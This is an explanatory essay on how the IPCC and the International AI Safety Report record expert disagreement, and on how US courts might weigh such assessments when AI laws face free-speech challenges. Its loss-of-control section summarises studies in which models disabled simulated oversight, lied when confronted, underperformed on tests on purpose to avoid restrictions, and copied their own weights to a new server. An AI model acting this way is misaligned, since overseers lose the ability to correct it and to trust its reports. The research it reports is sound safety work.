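# Scientific assessments that record disagreement: the International AI Safety Report and the IPCC's use in American climate litigation

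## Scientific assessments, official records and standards of review

A scientific assessment is a report by a commissioned group of experts who review existing research for decision-makers and run no new experiments. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988, and American judges have encountered them repeatedly in lawsuits over greenhouse gases. The newer International AI Safety Report covers the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and states that experts disagree about the most serious ones.

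Several American states now have AI safety laws, and AI companies have started to challenge state AI laws in court. A state might defend such a law by citing a scientific assessment that records disagreement among experts. Whether the assessment can support the law depends on who made the challenged decision and how closely the court reviews it.

### What an assessment is

In 2007 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, compared eight past assessment processes, including the IPCC's. It defined assessments as "collective, deliberative processes by which experts review, analyze, and synthesize scientific knowledge" in response to what users need to know. In a single study, one team reports what it observed, usually on a question it chose, whereas experts conducting an assessment start from someone else's question and have to weigh studies that conflict,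 vary in quality or leave gaps.

An assessment also goes further than an ordinary literature review. *What are assessments* (Kowarsch, 2014) explains that assessors must say how much confidence each finding deserves and what the findings might imply for policy. Both tasks take judgment, so readers care a good deal about who was in the group and how it worked. The National Academies committee used three criteria: credibility (whether other scientists respect the technical work), legitimacy (whether the people with a stake think the process was fair) and salience (whether the result is relevant to the decision at hand).

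One side in a lawsuit normally hires an expert witness, who gives an opinion on that dispute and faces cross-examination. A scientific assessment, by contrast, is usually finished before the lawsuit begins and is written for neither party. That independence is probably much of its appeal to a judge. Lawyers on both sides can also quote from it without an author present to object.

The National Academies' *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions* distinguishes four settings for assessments, based on who commissions them. An official policy-making body may run one, as with the World Meteorological Organization's reviews of the ozone layer. Intergovernmental bodies with no power to decide policy may sponsor one, as with the IPCC. A national government may order one for itself, or an independent group with only loose official ties may assemble to conduct one.

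International bodies have tended to keep scientific assessment separate from regulation. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace this practice to a UN committee on atomic radiation that the General Assembly created in 1955. Its members evaluate sources of radiation and people's exposure to them, and leave safety standards to other bodies. In court, the decision under review is therefore an agency's or legislature's decision to regulate on the basis of an assessment, never the assessment itself.

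### Uncertainty and disagreement

Scientific uncertainty is a gap or spread in what the evidence shows, and it can exist even when experts agree on how to read the evidence. In 1979, a US National Research Council report estimated that the planet would warm by 1.5 to 4.5°C if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The experts agreed on this wide range, and a second report confirmed it in 1983.

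Recorded disagreement is a statement in an assessment that experts hold different views, with no finding on which view is right. Suppose the 1979 report had instead read, "Some climatologists expect less than 2°C, others expect more than 4°C, and we take no position." A policymaker would have had roughly the same span of numbers but much less information, with no way to tell from that sentence which camp had the better evidence or whether the truth might lie between them. The International AI Safety Report contains statements of this kind, notably on loss of control, which refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

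According to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a steering committee wrote for a workshop, IPCC authors assign each finding a confidence level based on the quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement in the literature. The confidence level therefore reflects disagreement among researchers, but a reader who sees only the level may not be able to tell how much they disagreed.

Assessors who record a disagreement have not necessarily failed. The National Academies committee counted defining disagreements more clearly among the useful things an assessment can do, and cautioned that assessors can settle a disputed question only where the available knowledge supports a clear answer. Velasco and colleagues think knowledge about AI does not yet do so, because scientists have reached no consensus on what AI is or what impact it can have. They think this lack of consensus makes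 AI policy unstable.

### Agencies and legislatures

An agency such as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has only the powers that a statute gives it. Congress writes the legal test, and the agency applies it and explains the result. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must judge whether emissions from new vehicles contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". If somebody sues, the court reviews the decision on the administrative record, meaning the documents before the agency when it decided, such as studies, assessments and public comments. The agency's lawyers generally cannot defend the decision with new studies or new reasons.

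A legislature can decide for itself whether to act because a danger is proven, because it is plausible, or because voters are worried. Its legislative record consists of the findings, hearings, reports and studies it had when it passed the law, and can be extensive or almost empty.

Congress had compiled an extensive record by the time it required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations in 1992, having held three years of hearings and written its findings into the statute. Cable companies challenged the law as a burden on their speech. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Congress has no duty to make the type of record that an agency or a court makes. Only three colleagues joined that part of the opinion, but Justice John Paul Stevens accepted the point in a footnote, so five of the nine justices agreed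 with it.

The U.S. Supreme Court initially found the evidence too thin to decide the case and sent it back for more. When the case returned in 1997, the Court upheld the law. It explained that Congress must base its conclusions on substantial evidence where free speech is at issue, but that judges should defer to its findings. Bryant and Simeone's *Remanding to Congress* called this practice "on the record" constitutional review and described it as new.

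A legislature does not need a record until a constitutional challenge requires one, and then it may need a fairly good one. It has an advantage over an agency here, because Kennedy's opinion allowed the government to present more evidence to the trial court after the law had passed.

### How hard a court looks

The standard of review is how strictly a court examines a decision. Courts usually review agency decisions under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. This standard is deferential, so judges check whether the agency gave reasons that its record supports, not whether they would have made the same decision.

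The standard of review for a statute depends on what the law affects. Courts apply rational-basis review, the most lenient constitutional test, to ordinary economic and safety laws, and uphold a law if the legislature could have had a reasonable ground for it. They apply intermediate scrutiny to many laws that burden speech without targeting its message. The government must then show an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest, which under *Turner* means that the law does not "burden substantially more speech than is necessary".

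Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law targets the content of speech or dictates what speakers must say. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws rarely survive this test.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, which includes advertising and, on some views, much more. There is a more lenient test for compelled commercial disclosures, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*. Under that test, the government may require statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and do not unduly burden the business.

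### Why an AI safety law may meet a free-speech challenge

Two kinds of provision common in laws about dangerous AI models can prevent rational-basis review, the standard one might expect for a safety law.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that a government regulates a company's speech when it compels the company to publish information about its products.

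The other is a restriction on releasing a model, where the objection is that software can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is harder to say whether it also protects a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that no human reads. Elon Musk's company xAI made a related argument when it sued Colorado over a state AI law in April 2026. It claimed that restricting how developers design AI systems violates the First Amendment, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026).

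Parties who agree that a law regulates speech still dispute the level of scrutiny, since it can decide the case. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data. xAI challenged the law and asked for strict scrutiny, while the state asked for intermediate scrutiny, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He reasoned that the summaries help the public compare models on the market and so probably count as commercial speech. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

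xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard argument on November 18, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of November 28. A broad ruling for the company could reach well past training data, to SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

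Nine days before that argument, a divided panel of the same court had drawn fine distinctions on these questions in a case about two California laws on climate disclosure. In its preliminary ruling, the panel decided only which claims are likely to succeed.

The panel applied intermediate scrutiny to the duty to report emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy, and found it likely valid. The judges credited studies finding that such mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). They applied strict scrutiny to the duties to report emissions elsewhere in the company's value chain and to report climate-related financial risk, and found both likely invalid. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the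 judges reasoned that the risk reports would make companies predict uncertain matters such as future legislation and litigation, and give value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject.

An AI developer's safety disclosures could fall on either side of that line. A list of the tests a company ran on a model resembles an emissions figure, while an estimate of the chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe looks more like the climate-risk forecast. But the panel was not considering an AI law, and other judges may draw the line elsewhere.

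Disputed science can also affect the level of scrutiny directly, through the word "uncontroversial" in the *Zauderer* test. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's required notice about cell-phone radiation while acknowledging disagreement over the danger. Sokhansanj and Arnold recount that courts have since struck down compelled cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because judges took scientific debate over the risk as a sign of controversy. If a state cites a page of an assessment to show that serious experts fear a risk, the company might therefore cite the disagreement recorded on that page to show that the risk is controversial.

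### Why the climate cases do not settle it

The obvious precedents are the Supreme Court's decision in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) and the litigation over the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding, which concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and which the agency repealed in 2026. Scientific assessments were central evidence in both. But in both, judges were reviewing an agency's decision, and nobody claimed that the agency had violated a right to free speech. Congress had already chosen a lenient test, since "may reasonably be anticipated" does not require certainty. The parties disputed whether the EPA had applied that test and whether its reasons were sound.

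A legislature that passes an AI safety law has no earlier statute of that sort to rely on. If a company sues under the First Amendment, the test comes from the Constitution. The evidence the state needs could range from almost none, under rational-basis review, to more than any assessment could supply, under strict scrutiny. The climate cases can still show how judges read an assessment whose authors were unsure, and how much doubt they will accept in someone else's decision. They do not settle whether a legislature may burden speech based on an assessment whose authors report that experts disagree and decline to say who is right.

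## How the IPCC states certainty, dissent and government approval

Climate scientists also disagree with one another, and the IPCC has written rules for how its authors should handle these disagreements. The rules cover who writes a report, how the authors grade each finding, and what governments may change before publication. Judges who treat an IPCC finding as reliable do so in large part because of these rules.

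### How a report is made

Governments are the members of the IPCC, and they decide which reports it will write. A full assessment usually has three volumes, one from each Working Group. The volumes cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways of cutting emissions.

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), experts at a scoping meeting draft an outline, and the governments, meeting as the Panel, agree on the scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. Each Working Group's bureau, a small committee that the governments elect, makes the final choice and may add experts whom nobody nominated. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, and must tell the Panel how far it succeeded.

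The authors write a first draft from the published research, and outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on it. Experts and governments then review a revised draft at the same time, and each government sends a single set of comments. The authors then write the final draft. The IPCC eventually publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' answers, so a lawyer can look up reviewers' objections to a passage and how the authors replied.

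IPCC authors must identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support" and set out the arguments for them. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who do not write any of it. They advise the authors on contentious questions and make sure that the text adequately reflects genuine controversies (IPCC 2024).

Government delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short part of a report that most officials and journalists read, by going through it line by line with the authors. They accept the underlying chapters but do not approve them in this way. According to the IPCC (2018), acceptance means that the chapters are comprehensive, objective and balanced, and involves no discussion of individual lines. The cover of an accepted volume must carry the words "but not approved in detail".

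The wording that delegates agree for the summary has to match the facts in the chapters, and the lead authors are there to object if it departs from the evidence. However, authors may also have to adjust a chapter afterwards to make it consistent with the approved summary. They must list those changes in writing, but a critic could still fairly call this politicians editing science.

Velasco and colleagues think that line-by-line approval secures political support from all 195 governments, but slows the process and involves some negotiation over what the summary emphasises or softens. Oil-producing countries, for instance, have sometimes opposed references to fossil fuels. Governments can also hold up the whole process. In October 2025 they again failed to agree on a timeline for the next assessment (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Many wanted the main volumes finished for a 2028 review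 of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to read the drafts.

A sentence that both oil exporters and low-lying island states have agreed to is probably cautious. That makes it hard to attack as alarmist, though it may also understate the danger.

### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors express certainty in calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary with two scales. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out the current version in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010), which they wrote partly in response to an independent review of the IPCC that year.

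The first scale, confidence, describes how well founded a finding is, in five levels from very low to very high. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence generally rises as the evidence becomes more robust and agreement increases.

Two teams could put their findings in the same square of the grid and choose different confidence levels, as long as confidence tends to rise with evidence and agreement. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should give no confidence level and report "limited evidence, low agreement". If the evidence is robust or agreement is high, but not both, they give a confidence level when they can.

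The second scale, likelihood, describes how probable an outcome is. Authors may use it when they can quantify the uncertainty using statistics, models or expert judgment.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
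| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

Authors sometimes add "extremely likely" for 95–100%, "more likely than not" for anything above 50%, and "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%. The ranges overlap, so an outcome rated "very likely" is also "likely".

The two scales are easy to confuse, but confidence is not a probability. A weather forecaster with good data and models that agree can have high confidence that the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%. A lawyer who argues that "medium confidence" means a 50% chance has misread the report. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they do not know. An even split among experts over whether a disaster will happen does not mean that the chance is 50%.

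When the evidence is overwhelming, authors can state a finding as fact, without qualifiers. In the 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, Allan, Arias and colleagues called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. A few paragraphs later, they found it very likely that humans had contributed to surface melting in Greenland, but reported only limited evidence, with medium agreement, of human influence on the loss of Antarctic ice.

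The same summary maps observed changes in extreme weather and marks disagreement separately from missing data. Striped hexagons show regions with low agreement about the type of change, and grey ones show regions with too little data or research to judge.

Each key finding also needs a "traceable account", the guidance's term for a passage in the chapter that explains how the authors judged the evidence and the agreement. This may be more useful to a court than the label, because it contains the reasons.

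Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups of experts tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They add that experts tend to underestimate uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of how a system works, or from competing theories of it.

### A worked example: climate sensitivity

In *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*, Somerville (2025) defines climate sensitivity as the warming expected at equilibrium from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. It is among the most important numbers in climate science, but nobody can measure it directly. Scientists estimate it from the temperature record since the 19th century, from warm and cold periods in the distant past, and from the physics of processes such as cloud formation, often using climate models.

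In 2007 the Fourth Assessment gave a best estimate of about 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C. Six years later the Fifth Assessment lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C and gave no best estimate. Pearce (2013) drew attention to a footnote that attributed this to "a lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence and studies".

Several studies based on recent observed warming had produced lower estimates of climate sensitivity than the climate models did. Climate Lab Book's *Comments on the GWPF climate sensitivity report*, a reply to a British think tank that favoured the lower values, points out that such studies often rely on short records with gaps in coverage. The resulting ranges are so wide that it is hard to have much confidence in any single best value.

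After six more years of research, the IPCC's range was wider than before and matched the 1.5 to 4.5°C that the National Research Council had published in 1979. The IPCC recorded the disagreement and also assessed how likely different values were. In the technical summary, which GreenFacts reproduces, it judged with high confidence that the true value was likely to be in that range and extremely unlikely to be below 1°C, and with medium confidence that it was very unlikely to be above 6°C.

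In percentages, this meant a chance of at least 66% that the value was between 1.5 and 4.5°C, at most 5% that it was below 1°C and at most 10% that it was above 6°C. The scientists had therefore nearly ruled out that doubling carbon dioxide would cause almost no warming. An opponent of climate regulation could still have quoted the footnote by itself to show, accurately, that they could not agree.

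In 2021 the Sixth Assessment again gave a best estimate of climate sensitivity: 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The likely range was half as wide as in 2013. The very likely range was 3°C wide, the same as the 2013 likely range, but its stated probability was at least 90% rather than 66%.

The IPCC's *Headline Statements* attribute the change to better knowledge of climate processes, past climates and how the climate responds to added heat. For example, researchers had found that the pattern of recent ocean warming had temporarily held down the global temperature, which helps explain why studies of the recent record had pointed to low values. The IPCC also stopped counting the sensitivity of climate models as a separate line of evidence, then compared and combined the remaining lines.

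They had high confidence in the lower limit of 2°C but only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5°C. Mastrandrea and colleagues had advised giving probabilities where confidence is high or very high, so the authors stretched the guidance a little to say something about the worst outcomes. That was probably right, because policymakers have more reason to care about 5°C than about 2°C.

The IPCC thus records disagreement within a graded finding. The 2013 report stated what the studies disagreed about and which values it nonetheless excluded. A judge could have used those exclusions to decide whether a government's fear of serious warming was reasonable.

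Climate sensitivity, however, is a favourable case because scientists disagreed about the size of an effect that nearly everyone accepted, and they had several independent ways to estimate it. If experts disagree about whether something can happen at all, and have little evidence either way, the IPCC's guidance leads to a rating of "limited evidence, low agreement", with no confidence level or probability. Such a finding is hardly more useful to a court than a plain statement that experts disagree, apart from the traceable account that must accompany it.

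### Whether consensus hides the worst outcomes

Some scientists believe that the IPCC's way of reaching agreement makes its reports too reassuring. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that this process draws attention to the expected outcome and away from the extremes. They thought governments no longer needed persuading that climate science was credible, and would gain more from a full account of what scientists did not know.

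Their main example, which Grist quotes at length, was sea level. The 2007 summary projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. That range left out the possibility that ice sheets in Greenland and West Antarctica might slide into the sea faster, because no model could represent the process well. Yet satellites had already recorded part of this process. In 2002 a large section of Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up.

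The upper limit in the 2001 report had been 88 cm, so the omission would have led a reader who compared the two reports to conclude that the danger had shrunk, when in fact scientists had become less sure about the ice. The 2007 summary also had no estimate for West Antarctica after 2100, although the ice there could raise sea level by about 5 metres. Oppenheimer and colleagues presumed that the authors had left out an estimate because they could not agree on one.

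They compared this with research on the ozone layer. Before 1985, most scientists discounted certain chemical reactions, and nearly all models omitted them. Then researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and those reactions turned out to be the cause.

Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the Working Group that produced the 2007 report, defended it with Alley and colleagues in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called the criticism misleading and pointed to the summary's passages on the ice sheets. They had a good point, since the summary did warn that larger rises were possible and that scientists understood the ice too poorly to give an upper limit.

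Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) answered in *Response* that a number in a prominent table carries much more weight than a caveat in the text. People were already citing 59 cm as the maximum without qualification. Both sides described the document correctly and disagreed mainly about how people would read it. This problem may be less serious in court than in public debate, because judges tend to read more closely than journalists and the opposing lawyer has good reason to point out a caveat.

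O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, examined why the IPCC's 2007 report did not project the future of the West Antarctic ice. They attributed this partly to new research and partly to causes within the IPCC, including how it chose people for the writing groups and how those people worked together. Different groups might have made a projection from the same evidence. This makes it harder to treat an IPCC finding, or the absence of one, as a neutral summary of the science.

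The IPCC has since moved some way towards its critics. Its 2010 guidance encourages authors to describe improbable outcomes with severe effects, and the 2021 summary included one for sea level. The summary could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 with very high emissions. It gave this low confidence because scientists did not understand the ice sheets well enough.

Oppenheimer and colleagues had also proposed the more radical remedy of short reports on single dangers, perhaps written by competing teams of experts. Two competing reports would record the disagreement and each side's evidence. They might serve a legislature worried about a rare catastrophe better than one agreed summary, which can leave out the minority view that prompted the worry.

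### How readers understand the likelihood terms

The fixed vocabulary works only if readers understand the words as the authors intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois, about 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the 2007 report and estimated the probability its authors meant, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit.

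The experiment had four groups. One saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of terms and percentages at any time. The third saw the IPCC's full numerical range beside each term in the text, and the fourth saw a narrower range.

Without numbers in the text, 53% of the best estimates were outside the IPCC's range. The volunteers read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Their median reading of "very likely", which should mean above 90%, was 86%, and a quarter of them put it below 70%. Their median reading of "very unlikely", which should mean below 10%, was much further off, at 33%.

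Access to the table helped little. Budescu and colleagues found that only 6% of people with the table gave a range for "very likely" that stayed entirely within the official limits, compared with 3% of those without it. Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better. The share of best estimates outside the official limits fell to 41%, and the median for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%.

The researchers had rewritten four sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which produced some awkward double negatives, such as a trend being very unlikely not to continue. These might have confused people, although the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. They also found no consistent link between people's answers and their attitudes to climate change, so political bias does not seem to explain the misreadings.

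*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study that later repeated the test in 24 countries, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of people understood the terms correctly from the words alone, and 40% when the percentages appeared beside them. Budescu suggested to them that some people may have let their opinions about the climate influence their answers, which would explain why so many misread the terms even with the percentages shown.

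Budescu wanted the IPCC to print a numerical range with every term and to redefine the terms to fit ordinary usage, so that "likely" might mean 60% to 85%. When he applied definitions of this kind to the Australian and British answers, about 40% were consistent with them, compared with 26% for the official definitions. But "likely" would then mean something different in new reports than in old ones, and anyone comparing them, including a court, would have to keep track of the change.

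IPCC authors disagreed about the proposal. Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, told Verma and colleagues that the IPCC should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary, saw no need for change, because officials from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and none had seriously objected. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the volunteers in the experiments misread the terms without noticing. A researcher who worked with Budescu later wrote in *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, published by Shaping Tomorrow's World, that the IPCC had amended its guidelines partly in response to the 2009 experiment. The IPCC still kept the words as its main method.

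None of the experiments tested judges. Judges have more time than volunteers and get help from lawyers on both sides, but the results for the group with the table suggest that access to definitions is not enough. A lawyer who quotes "very unlikely" would be wise to put "0–10%" next to it. Otherwise the judge may mistake a small risk for a one-in-three chance, or underestimate strong evidence.

### What government approval adds in court

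European courts and the International Court of Justice have relied on IPCC reports to decide what governments must do about climate change. In each case it helped that governments had endorsed the reports.

In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order, won by the environmental group Urgenda, that required the Dutch state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges based the duty on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. They based the 25% figure on the IPCC's 2007 report, which estimated that developed countries would need to cut emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020 to keep warming to about 2°C. The state accepted the science of climate change but argued that politicians should choose the target.

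The 25% to 40% range came from a chapter of the 2007 report, not from its Summary for Policymakers, so governments had accepted it without approving it line by line. But after publication they referred to it repeatedly at the annual UN climate conferences. The court took this as evidence of a high degree of international agreement, so the governments' later use of the range mattered more than the formal procedure.

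In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights cited the IPCC's procedures as a reason to give its reports particular weight. An association of older Swiss women, the KlimaSeniorinnen, had complained that Switzerland was doing too little to protect them from the effects of climate change, including heatwaves. By sixteen votes to one, the judges found that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life. The judges pointed to the IPCC's methods for choosing literature, its review and approval process, and its mechanism for correcting errors, which it set up after critics found mistakes in the 2007 report. They also noted that neither Switzerland nor the other governments taking part in the case had challenged the IPCC's findings.

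The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' legal obligations on climate change. Before the hearings, the judges met a group of IPCC scientists to improve their understanding of the reports. The opinion was unanimous but is not binding. In it, the judges recorded that participants in the case agreed that IPCC reports are the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change, so the court did not have to decide between rival experts.

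Government approval of an IPCC summary works much like a concession, because officials who have approved a summary line by line can hardly argue in court later that it is wrong. In all three proceedings, the governments whose duties were in question were members of the IPCC.

An AI company that sues an American state is in a different position, because it has not approved the assessment's findings. The state could still argue, as the European judges also did, that careful selection and review make an assessment trustworthy, but the company could dispute any finding and bring its own experts. International agreement would also help the state less, because the Dutch judges could use it to interpret a human rights treaty, while an American judge applying the First Amendment asks whether the state's evidence justifies the burden on speech.

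## How the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel on AI present disagreement

The International AI Safety Report lacks the government approval that gave IPCC reports so much weight in European courts. Independent experts control the text and write openly about their disagreements, so they need not soften a sentence to satisfy a government delegation. The drawback is that no government or individual contributor has formally accepted any particular sentence.

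### Mandate, writers and reviewers

Governments asked for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 because they wanted a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The report focuses on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

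*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) was an interim version that 75 experts put together in six months. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 and listed 96 contributors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, which came out on 3 February 2026 (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). They narrowed it to "emerging risks", those from the most capable systems, and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright.

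More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A group of senior scientists, an Expert Advisory Panel, and representatives of companies and civil society groups then commented on a full draft. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). But the panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the content and adopted the comments they thought appropriate. The British government provides part of the secretariat and owns the copyright, though Bengio wrote in 2024 that it had agreed to leave the scientists completely independent.

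Bengio kept AI companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence because they do much of the relevant research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 draft. The report marks references from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can check how much of the evidence on a point comes from firms with a stake in it.

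The contributors hold very different opinions. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who is well known for doubting such predictions.

The first two versions and a shorter update from October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), carry the same disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. The 2026 edition softens this slightly to "does not necessarily represent". Under either wording, it would be wrong to tell a court that "100 experts found" something. It would be more accurate to say that a team of writers reached a conclusion after more than 100 experts had contributed to or commented on the work.

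The International AI Safety Report also recommends no policies. Its chapter on risks opens with a warning that including a risk "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action". A company's lawyers would surely quote that sentence against a state that relied on the chapter.

### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

The International AI Safety Report's section on loss of control is about eight pages long, and its main statement about expert opinion is two sentences long. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion "varies greatly" on how likely people are to lose control of AI. One camp finds the idea implausible, and the other thinks the scenarios "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because the harm could be so severe.

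The writers do not count the experts in each camp, give probabilities or judge which camp has the better argument. Their description of the worried camp is so broad that someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% could both accept it. The references help a little, since they include work by people on each side.

According to the same section, sceptics argue either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that people will use monitoring to detect and prevent dangerous behaviour. The first argument implies little need for safeguards against this risk, while the second depends on safeguards working.

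Loss of control would require an AI system to have the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about these conditions.

Most of the evidence concerns abilities. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and produced false statements when the researchers confronted them. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. During evaluations, OpenAI's o3 model generated text about the possibility that the task was a test.

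These results come from artificial situations, and usually the models failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. The agents available when the section was written also lost track of long tasks. They could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they failed the identity checks that cloud companies require. In at least one study, however, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights.

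A system with such abilities might never use them against people, but it could if somebody instructed it to or if it was misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicted with what its developers or users intended. Researchers have produced simple cases of misalignment. In one, they trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether the misbehaviour of existing systems foreshadows anything worse.

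Deployment depends on people's choices. A system that helps run a power grid, or that can open accounts and rent computing power, has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The report also says that companies under competitive pressure may cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop.

Moderate differences over each condition can produce a very large difference overall. If one expert gives the three conditions probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the combined chance is 3%. Another expert who gives 90%, 70% and 80% arrives at about 50%. Two people could read the same experiments and reach opposite conclusions in this way, though these numbers are made up and the section contains none like them.

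Some of the section's findings hold whichever camp is right. Bengio and colleagues state without qualification that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control. They also treat it as established that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. A government concerned about the quality of safety testing could rely on the second finding without taking a position on human extinction.

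The report concedes that there is too little evidence to determine whether and how today's AI capabilities and propensities would develop into a loss-of-control risk.

### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and jobs

Experts are also unsure or divided about other risks in the 2026 edition, but for different reasons and with better evidence.

Criminals and state-sponsored groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and Bengio and colleagues call the evidence for this strong. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people intervening only at critical decisions. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software.

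The writers could not say whether AI had made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall. Recorded attacks may have increased because of AI, because defenders became better at detecting them, or for unrelated reasons. They also could not say whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, since both can use AI to look for the same flaws. This uncertainty is mainly scientific, and more data on incidents could narrow it.

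Data on biological weapons are much harder to collect. Researchers can measure what a model knows, and one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But they have little evidence of what a malicious person could do with a model's help. Some experts argue that a novice would still struggle to obtain equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures.

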